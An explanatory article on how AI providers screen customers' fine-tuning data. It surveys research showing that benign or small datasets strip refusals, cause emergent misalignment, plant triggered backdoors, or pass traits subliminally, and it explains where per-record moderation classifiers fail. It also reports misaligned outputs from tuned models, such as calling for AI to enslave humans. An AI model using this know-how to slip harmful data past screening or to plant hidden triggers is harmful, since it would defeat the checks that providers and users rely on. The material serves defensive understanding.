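# How AI providers screen customers' fine-tuning data for hidden misalignment

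## Fine-tuning as a hosted service and where it can be checked

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. Several companies sell it as a hosted service. The customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, the provider trains a custom version of one of its language models on them, and the customer sends requests to that version over the internet. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with fine-tuned versions of just two OpenAI models.

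Hosted fine-tuning lets customers alter a model that its provider has trained to be safe, so providers screen fine-tuning jobs. Openly harmful uploads are easier to catch than covert datasets, in which each record passes inspection but the records together teach harmful behaviour, sometimes without anyone intending it.

### Closed models and refusals

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine what it writes. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an interface that accepts and returns text. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models work this way.

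Before release, the provider gives the raw model safety training. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which the model learns first from examples of good answers and then from human feedback on its own answers. Among other things, it learns to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for working malware. Some newer models instead help with the safe part of such a request and leave out the rest, for the same purpose.

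A customer's fine-tuning comes after the safety training, which the provider does not normally repeat once the job is done. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, give two reasons. The safety dataset is too large to train on again for every job, and doing so might undo part of what the customer paid for. The provider is in effect relying on the model's refusals to survive fine-tuning. In January 2024 Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, already doubted that they would, and argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning interface is much closer in risk to an open model, whose weights anyone can download.

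### One job from start to finish

Customers can often get what they want by writing better instructions. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists the added benefits of fine-tuning: the model can learn from more examples than fit into one request, each request is shorter and cheaper, private data doesn't have to be in every prompt, and a small model can become good enough at one task to replace a large one.

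Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gives sample data for a harmless task, training a chatbot to answer factual questions correctly and sarcastically. Each record contains a line describing the chatbot's character, a question, and the answer the model should learn. For example, when asked who wrote the *Odyssey*, the chatbot should name Homer and add that he was nobody special. The customer saves the records in a text file, one per line, and uploads it.

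OpenAI and Microsoft both require at least ten records and suggest starting with fifty. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) recounts an earlier attack in which ten records were enough to make a model answer arbitrary harmful questions. Microsoft tells customers that ten are too few to change a model's answers noticeably, which may be true of tone but is a bad guide to safety. At the upper end, Google Cloud has accepted files of up to ten million text records for some Gemini models, which would take one reviewer about fourteen working years to check at ten seconds per record.

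Next the customer picks a base model and a few settings. The main settings are the number of epochs (complete passes through the file), the batch size (how many records the software processes before each adjustment of the weights) and a multiplier on the learning rate (how large each adjustment is). Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends leaving the settings alone on a first attempt. OpenAI and Microsoft also let a customer start from a model that the customer has already fine-tuned. This affects screening because some checks compare the model before and after the job, and the "before" model may already include the customer's earlier fine-tuning.

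During the run, the software measures how improbable the model finds the desired answer and adjusts the weights to make it more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the usual quantity to reduce is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This formula has no term for safety. Any change to the weights that makes the desired answers more likely lowers $L$, whatever else it does to the model.

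Most services train only a small add-on to the model. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter beside them. For a square matrix of weights $W$ with $d$ rows, the adapter adds two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and the tuned model uses $W + BA$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the job trains 131,072 numbers for that matrix instead of 16.8 million. A small adapter can still do a lot of damage. In LoRA experiments by Huang and colleagues, harmful answers rose with the share of harmful records in the training data, while accuracy on the customer's task barely changed.

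A run takes minutes to hours. The sample job in OpenAI's guide made ten passes over the training data and finished in about fifteen minutes. The customer then receives a name for the new model, beginning with "ft:", to use in its requests, but never receives the weights. The provider saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model, at the end of each pass and keeps the last three available. A safety test of only the final version would therefore leave two usable models unexamined.

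The sarcastic chatbot is an example of supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies prompts with the answers it wants. In preference fine-tuning, usually direct preference optimisation (DPO), the customer supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and the model learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader defined by the customer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader therefore determines much of what the model learns, and a check of the prompts alone would miss this. Egler and colleagues worked only with supervised fine-tuning jobs, so their results may not apply to the other two methods.

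### The five points at which a provider can step in

The first place to check is the customer's account. The provider decides who may run jobs and on which models, and it can withdraw permission. OpenAI, for example, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and its *Deprecations* page lists 6 January 2027 as the date when remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs. Microsoft also separates permissions within the customer's organisation, so an employee with permission to train a model cannot necessarily deploy it.

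The provider can next check the training file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes software that checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible and does not charge for the attempt.

The provider runs the training and chooses the method, which it can change, for instance by mixing in safety examples or restricting how far the weights may move. Huang and colleagues assume that customers control only the data. This is not quite right, because Microsoft and Google also let customers adjust some settings.

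The provider can test the finished model before handing it over. Microsoft simulates conversations with it and blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate.

The last point at which a provider can check a model is during live use. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a procedure for GPT-5 in which software sorts incoming requests by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and if it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user if the customer has attached an identifier to each person's requests. The published criteria cover suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. This kind of procedure targets people who ask for dangerous things, so it offers little protection when a model gives a bad answer to an innocent request.

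Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, use a coarser division into before, during and after tuning. They tested attacks from one phase against defences from another and found that the defences rarely worked outside their own phase. Some of their tests used models of one to four billion parameters, far smaller than those a large provider hosts, so the specific failures may not carry over to larger models. The result still supports checking at several points, which a hosting provider is well placed to do because it holds the training file, the model before and after tuning, and the traffic.

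### Three kinds of customer

A customer may mean harm. Egler and colleagues assume that the customer wants help the ordinary model would refuse. Huang and colleagues describe a customer who corrupts the model and draws harmful answers out of it to get the provider into legal trouble.

Other customers are careless. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news articles and asks for training articles from all sides. The articles it collects are lopsided on some issues, and the model learns the slant. Huang and colleagues say carelessness is the more common case, but they give no count.

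The remaining customer is honest, but someone has tampered with its data. Bowen and colleagues describe an attacker who writes harmful material and posts it where model developers are likely to collect it. Their scenario concerns the developers' own training data, but a customer that fills its fine-tuning file with text from the web is exposed in the same way.

A provider usually can't tell from an uploaded file whether the customer is careless, hostile, or a victim of tampering, and the best response differs for each. A message naming the offending categories gives a careless customer what it needs to clean up its data, but a hostile customer can learn from it what to disguise next time. Suspending the account may stop a hostile customer, but in a tampering case it cuts off the victim's service without affecting the person who planted the material.

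### Two ways for a model to go wrong

Fine-tuning can damage a model in two ways, which *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) compares directly. Models tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but otherwise behaved much as before. Models tuned to write insecure code still refused most explicit harmful requests, but they gave violent advice to people with ordinary problems and declared that AI should enslave humans (an effect known as emergent misalignment). On a selected set of questions, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

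A provider that tests only for refusals could pass the second model.

Lost refusals are fairly easy to define. The tester collects requests that any provider would want its model to decline, sends them, and counts how often the model helps. Egler and colleagues used an existing set of 330 such requests in 11 categories. There is no comparable list for a model that behaves badly without being asked to, because the bad answer may come in reply to anything. It is also not obvious what to count. Praise for Nazi ideology clearly counts, but poor medical advice may be a sign of misalignment or just an error.

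The measured rate of misaligned answers also depends heavily on how the tester asks. Betley and colleagues started with eight open-ended questions, and the rate rose when they required replies in a format resembling the training data. Some models that had appeared aligned on the original questions then gave misaligned answers. A low score on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence about how a model will answer others.

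Testers can also miss rare behaviour by chance. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, a tester who reads 300 answers still has about a 5% chance of seeing no harmful ones ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). Scores can also shift for reasons unrelated to the data, which affects tests of refusal as well. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used 150 fine-tuned checkpoints to examine whether safety measurements hold steady across random seeds and lengths of training.

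Either kind of damage can depend on a trigger, a feature of the input that switches on behaviour the model otherwise does not show. Li and colleagues treat whether there is a trigger as a separate question from what the behaviour is, which seems right. Tests that don't include the trigger may miss the damage.

### How to score a check

Most checks give each job a score, and the job is flagged as harmful if its score is at or above a threshold the provider picks. The detection rate is the share of harmful jobs that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags.

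Suppose a check scores nine jobs from 0 to 10. The four harmful jobs get 9, 8, 5 and 3, and the five harmless ones get 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1.

| Threshold | Harmful jobs flagged | Detection rate | Harmless jobs flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful jobs but also flags more jobs from honest customers, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this trade-off as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful job scores higher in 17 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Random guessing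 would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it can mislead a provider because it gives weight to thresholds that no business would use. Egler and colleagues tested two versions of their auditing agent, a language model that uses tools to investigate a fine-tuning job. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.811, but at a false positive rate of 1%, one detected 4.2% of harmful cases and the other 56.2%.

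Even if a check flags just 1% of harmless jobs, most of the jobs it flags can be harmless. Suppose that 10 jobs in 10,000 are harmful and the provider uses the better of those two agents. On average, it would flag between five and six of the harmful jobs and about a hundred harmless ones, so roughly one flagged job in nineteen would be harmful. The true share of harmful jobs could be higher or lower, and the usefulness of a flag depends on that share as much as on the quality of the check.

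## How harmless-looking data can change a model's behaviour

A check of the training file can succeed only if the file contains something detectable. Researchers know of at least four ways that acceptable-looking records can make a model behave badly. A person reading the file would have a fair chance of noticing some and almost no chance of noticing others.

### Loss of refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

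Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after fine-tuning. They used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5. For each fine-tuning dataset, they kept the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) the same before and after training, so the prompt can't explain a change in the rate.

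Some of their training data was openly harmful. They also wrote ten records that contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first. Finally, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets that developers use to make models better at following ordinary instructions.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful records, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
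| 10 obedience records, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful records cost less than 20 cents, and training Llama on them took only five weight updates. Alpaca weakened Llama's safety more with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, but extra epochs didn't reliably weaken it further. After training on ordinary data, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a trigger, and its harmfulness rate rose from 4.2% on plain requests to 63.3% when the trigger was present.

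The study's researchers also wrote Stanford HAI's summary of it for policymakers, so the summary isn't separate evidence. In it, they suggested that fine-tuning had removed a restraint rather than taught new bad behaviour, because the tuned models helped with many tasks that appeared nowhere in the training data. They added that no known countermeasure was guaranteed to prevent this, and advised policymakers to concentrate on how people use the models.

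Both models are long out of date, but the effect still appears, at least in small open models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both became substantially less safe, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies for the claim that a hundred benign records can severely damage a model's safety. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, quote a milder result from other researchers, a 6.51% increase in harmful answers after benign fine-tuning. How much safety a model loses evidently depends a lot on the model, the data and the settings, so a provider would have to measure the loss on its own models.

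Nobody has settled why this happens. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model loses part of its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful is in tension with being harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists other possible explanations from the literature: a few outlier records that push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety, overly aggressive training settings, and the shape of the loss surface around the original weights. It argues for another explanation, that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. That would help explain why refusals are easy to lose and fairly easy to restore.

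The right explanation determines what a provider should look for. If a few outliers cause most of the damage, the provider could try to find them by measuring each record's effect on the model, since the outliers read like any other record. If the settings are to blame, there may be nothing wrong with the file. Someone who read all of Alpaca would find no record that pointed to the loss of refusals and no suspicious pattern across the set. By contrast, a person who read all ten obedience records in a row would probably have noticed what they had in common, although neither OpenAI's moderation software nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them.

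### Emergent misalignment

The training examples that cause emergent misalignment contain something wrong, but not something that a filter for violence or hate looks for. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, with answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The 20% rate of misaligned answers given earlier comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the replies were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, and this is the fairer figure.

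Two control datasets narrow down the cause. One kept the requests and replaced the answers with secure code. The other, the educational control, kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the original team's explanation, which is that supplying flawed code doesn't imply bad intentions when the user wants it. Insecure code alone doesn't produce the full effect. The effect seems to depend on what adding a flaw to someone's program without telling them implies about the assistant's character.

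The educational control has since proved weaker than it looked. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on it still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, and that they showed some misalignment when a prompt had an educational setting. Dubiński and colleagues, who include the lead author of the original study, then rephrased the test questions to resemble the training data. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3% to 0.4%. In GPT-4.1, the stated educational purpose had therefore made the misalignment depend on context rather than removing it.

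Researchers can also tie misalignment to a trigger on purpose, as Betley and colleagues did. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations of risky financial advice, each containing a trigger. Adding a training term designed to preserve the model's default character confined the bad behaviour more tightly to the trigger, without weakening it when the trigger was present.

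A trigger can also arise without anyone planning it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the questions were formatted to resemble the coding data, a model trained on a mix with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Files that customers assemble from several sources are also mixtures, so a provider may be more likely to see data like this than the pure insecure-code dataset.

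Fine-tuning on wrong answers in fields other than code can also make a model misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became misaligned, while models trained on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. One model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

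To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable idea, with only a few active at once. They ran the same test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose. They then amplified each of the top thousand in turn while the original model was answering. Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers.

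Their explanation is that a model must be able to write in the voice of many characters, some of them nasty, to predict the text it first learned from well. When the model is fine-tuned on bad advice, making one of those nasty characters more active lowers the loss $L$, because such a character would give bad advice. That character then also affects the model's answers to unrelated questions.

This is the best account available, because it rests on interventions as well as correlations. It is still incomplete. The team searched for features that control a behaviour it already knew about, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any tuned model's misbehaviour. One further result does fit well with the later work on mixtures. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the standard questions still brought out no misaligned answers.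 (Researchers have since used related internal directions, known as persona vectors, to screen data before training.)

Wang and colleagues also found the effect easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps reduced its misalignment to almost zero on their test. Dubiński and colleagues tested a similar repair using 10,000 good conversations. It worked fairly well, but the model still showed misalignment at a rate of 0.41% on prompts resembling the coding data.

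Researchers disagree about how many models are susceptible to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained an insecure-code and a secure-code version of each model and counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the difference between the two was statistically significant. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both runs. Smaller models may still be susceptible, because insecure code may be a weak way to produce the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite other work in which the much smaller Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice.

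They also saved checkpoints during training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment with at least 90% of the task learned. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable artefact of overtraining. "Overtraining" is a strong word, since each run made only one pass over 5,400 records and customers often make several.

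A November 2026 result seems at first to contradict them. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often a tuned model shows a behaviour inside the training domain, $p$, with how often it shows it elsewhere, $q$. Across settings, and even across the Qwen and Llama families, the two followed roughly one line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(q) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

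Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the probit function, converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. When the behaviour spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned it less well. Training only the later layers, however, made the line shallower for unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise tried various training schedules and found no strong run with better general alignment at the same or a lower training loss.

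The two views may be compatible, because the probit scale stretches out differences near 100%. With invented values of $a = -3.5$ and $b = 1$, a model that shows the trained behaviour 93% of the time in the trained domain would show it 2% of the time elsewhere, but at 99.9% in the trained domain it would show it 34% of the time elsewhere. Stopping slightly short of complete learning could therefore greatly reduce the behaviour elsewhere, even if any such reduction also weakens the behaviour in the trained domain.

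A reviewer can find the warning sign of emergent misalignment in a single record, but needs expertise to see it. The reviewer has to compare the answer with the request, because training on the same insecure code did much less harm when the user had asked for it. A random sample of 50 records from a large file with 5% insecure code would have a 92% chance of including at least one bad record. The reviewer would then have to spot the flaw and decide whether it was an honest mistake. Other records help with that decision, because security flaws in answer after answer are hard to explain as carelessness.

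### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, even an expert would find nothing wrong with any training record. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply that has the wrong format or contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, a fresh copy of the same base model that never sees the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal. In one of the paper's set-ups with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

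Animal preferences are a convenient stand-in for misaligned behaviour in experiments. Kitkana and Arora (2026) note in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that Cloud and colleagues showed misaligned behaviour can also pass from a teacher model to a student model.

The filter rules out the dull explanation, that a few mentions of the animal slipped through. Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem instead. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$ and that the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$. Let $z(\theta)$ be the model's outputs on some unrelated inputs, and let $J$ be the matrix that says how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument. The trait shifts the unrelated outputs by about

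$$z(\theta_0 + \Delta) - z(\theta_0) \approx J\Delta.$$

The student trains to close this gap. If the training reduces the squared error, one small gradient step with learning rate $\varepsilon$ changes the student's weights by

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, J^\top J \Delta.$$

To compare the direction of this step with the direction in which the teacher moved, multiply the two:

$$\Delta^\top \delta = \varepsilon\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

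Because a squared length can't be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher, to first order, and it points partly towards the teacher whenever the trait affects the unrelated outputs. Suppose the teacher got its trait from one small gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, on some loss $L_T$, so that $\Delta = -\eta \nabla L_T$. The student's step then lowers that loss by about $(\varepsilon/\eta)\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2$, so the student gets slightly better at what the teacher was trained to do without seeing any examples of it.

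The model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so a change that makes it express a preference for wolves also slightly shifts the number lists it produces. Training the model to reproduce that shift moves the weights in a direction that brings back some of the preference for wolves.

The proof uses the shared starting point twice, to ensure that the gap in outputs reflects only the trait and that the student's matrix $J$ is the same as the teacher's. If the models started out different, the step would involve two different matrices, and the product would not have to be positive.

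The theorem covers only the first of the thousands of steps in a training run. Kitkana and Arora tested later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained the student only to copy three spare outputs of the teacher on images of random noise, without any digits or labels. It still reached 55% accuracy on real digits, where guessing gives 10%. In 78% of updates, the step that copied the teacher also pointed very slightly in the direction that would have improved digit recognition. When the researchers removed this overlap from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the teacher as well as before. This is good causal evidence for the mechanism, but the network is far simpler than a language model. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical analysis of the same kind of network to reach a similar conclusion, that part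 of the overlap persists after the first step.

A preference passes between language models much more reliably when teacher and student share a base model, but it can pass without one. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a model turns a preference into shifts in its numbers in an essentially random way, so only a student with the same internal wiring can recover the preference from them. That would also explain why earlier researchers lost the effect when they shuffled the numbers or paraphrased the text. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between small Pythia models (160 million parameters) with different starting weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of student runs ended with a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When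 the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

A customer of a closed model can meet the shared-base condition without seeing the weights, by training a custom version of the model on the original's outputs. Honest customers may do this to avoid paying for human-written examples.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation, the add-on method described earlier. Nief and colleagues call it an "artifact" in their title because they found that transfer was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three models of seven or eight billion parameters. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia while training all the weights, so "artifact" is too strong.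 Hosted services commonly use these adapters, so the risk would still matter to providers even if the effect did depend on them.

The effect is fragile in ways that make it hard to test for. In the Qwen experiment with wolves, removing the system prompt that the student had seen in training cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that related traits can strengthen along with the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait alone may miss part of the change. Cloud told Hasson of *Scientific American* that the phenomenon isn't necessarily a reason for public concern, but that it shows how little people understand about the inner workings of these models. That seems a fair reading, since the experiments mostly concern favourite animals.

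A person reading the file cannot spot the bias, because a list of numbers from a wolf-loving model looks like any other list of numbers. The whole dataset, however, may carry a statistical trace. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the students' training data with a random draw that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in the Pythia model family and between 5% and 36% in the OLMo family. Software could in principle detect such a shift in frequencies, but only by comparing the data with what the unbiased model would have written, and in OLMo most of the signal was not in the frequencies.

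### Broad shifts from narrow or trivial facts

Records can also be true, or at least defensible, and readable by anyone, yet together teach a model to behave badly. In December 2025 Betley and another group of colleagues named this "weird generalization". Dubiński and colleagues describe one of that group's datasets, which has 90 questions with innocent personal answers, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, that each match Adolf Hitler's biography. Another 3,000 records are ordinary. The 90 share a formatting instruction, which became a trigger. The tuned GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless the instruction was present. When it was, in Dubiński and colleagues' own runs, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions.

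Data with even less content can change a model's behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) includes a version of Qwen3-14B trained only to match numbers with place names, such as Danzig, the German name for the Polish city of Gdańsk. The data contained no nationalist text, but the tuned model expressed German nationalist views unprompted and brought up imperial and Nazi history.

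No business would upload those datasets. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat tested more realistic data in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics that leaned right or left, were factually defensible and passed moderation. The model's views shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Data on workplace policy and on practical personal finance had the same effect. Training on food-safety answers made the model more willing to agree with users who held false beliefs about health. General ability hardly changed, and scores on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original. A customer who checked only whether the model still worked would not have noticed these shifts.

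The likely explanation resembles the one for emergent misalignment. The easiest way to make all the answers more probable at once is to make the model write like someone who would give them. A simplified calculation shows how weak hints can add up. Suppose the odds of a Hitler-like writer start at one in a billion, and each personal detail is only 1.3 times as likely from such a writer as from anyone else. If the details are independent, 90 of them multiply the odds by $1.3^{90}$, or about 18 billion, which makes the odds about 18 to 1 in favour of a Hitler-like writer. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation, but it may do something similar.

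Graham and colleagues found evidence both for this explanation and for its limits. When they showed the untuned model a few of the same examples in a prompt, its answers on other topics moved in the same direction. That fits the idea that the model infers what kind of writer produced the examples. Fine-tuning moved the answers much further. The model endorsed political violence and links between race and IQ, which nothing in defensible answers about economics would justify. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also reports that adding generic training data did not remove the effect.

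Careless customers probably pose more of a practical risk than hostile ones. In the earlier example, the news company's lopsided articles could shift the model's behaviour even on subjects the articles never covered.

The warning sign here is the combination of answers. No single answer about a composer or a tax is objectionable, so there are no grounds for a filter that checks one record at a time to reject it. A person who read the 90 biographical answers together might well recognise the man. But they are mixed with 3,000 ordinary records, so a reviewer who sampled 50 records from the file would see one or two of them on average, and would have no reason to compare them.

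## Content moderation of the uploaded file and what it misses

Providers usually screen an uploaded file with a content classifier, a model that scores text for harm. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025), they run classifiers on the training file before the job begins and reject files with too much flagged content. This screening is fast and inexpensive, but it judges each record separately, which is a serious weakness when no single record is harmful on its own.

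### From scores to a rejected file

The classifier gives record $i$ a score $s_{i,c}$, usually between 0 and 1, for each harm category $c$. The provider picks a threshold $\tau_c$ for each category and flags the record if any score reaches its threshold. A rule on the flags then decides what happens to the file. A simple rule rejects a file of $n$ records if the flagged share is larger than some tolerance $m$:

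$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, s_{i,c} \ge \tau_c \text{ for some } c \,\right] > m.$$

The bracket equals 1 for a flagged record and 0 otherwise. Suppose a file holds 1,000 customer-service conversations and the tolerance is 1%. In one conversation, a customer threatens a shop assistant. The record scores 0.8 for violence against a threshold of 0.5, so it is flagged. The file passes with ten flagged records in total and fails with eleven.

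A provider that tolerated no flags would reject most large files. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless records, a harmless file of ten records has about a 10% chance of at least one flag, and a harmless file of a thousand is nearly certain to have one. But if the provider accepts files with up to 1% of their records flagged, a file of 5,000 can include 50 flagged records. In the experiments described earlier, ten openly harmful records were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer most harmful requests. Ten such records might do less damage among thousands of ordinary ones, but a provider can't assume they will.

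The provider also has to decide which text to score. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the assistant declines, the record is good training data, but a classifier that reads the whole conversation may flag it. Scoring only the assistant's answer avoids that mistake but can miss answers, such as insecure code, that are wrong only in light of the request.

### How accurate a moderation classifier is

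OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that scores text and images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's accuracy on text as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the same as average precision. To calculate average precision, a tester ranks the items from highest score to lowest, stops at each harmful one, notes what share of the items so far are harmful, and averages those shares. In the earlier example of nine scored jobs, the harmful ones come first, second, fourth and sixth, so the shares are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, and the average precision is 0.85.

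| Subject | Broad category | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 | involving minors 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | graphic 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | stated intent 0.826; instructions 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | threatening 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | threatening 0.711 |
| Illicit acts | 0.747 | violent 0.725 |

The moderation model does best on sexual content, which tends to have a recognisable vocabulary. It does worse on advice about committing crimes and instructions for self-harm, which are most likely to teach a fine-tuned model to help with something dangerous.

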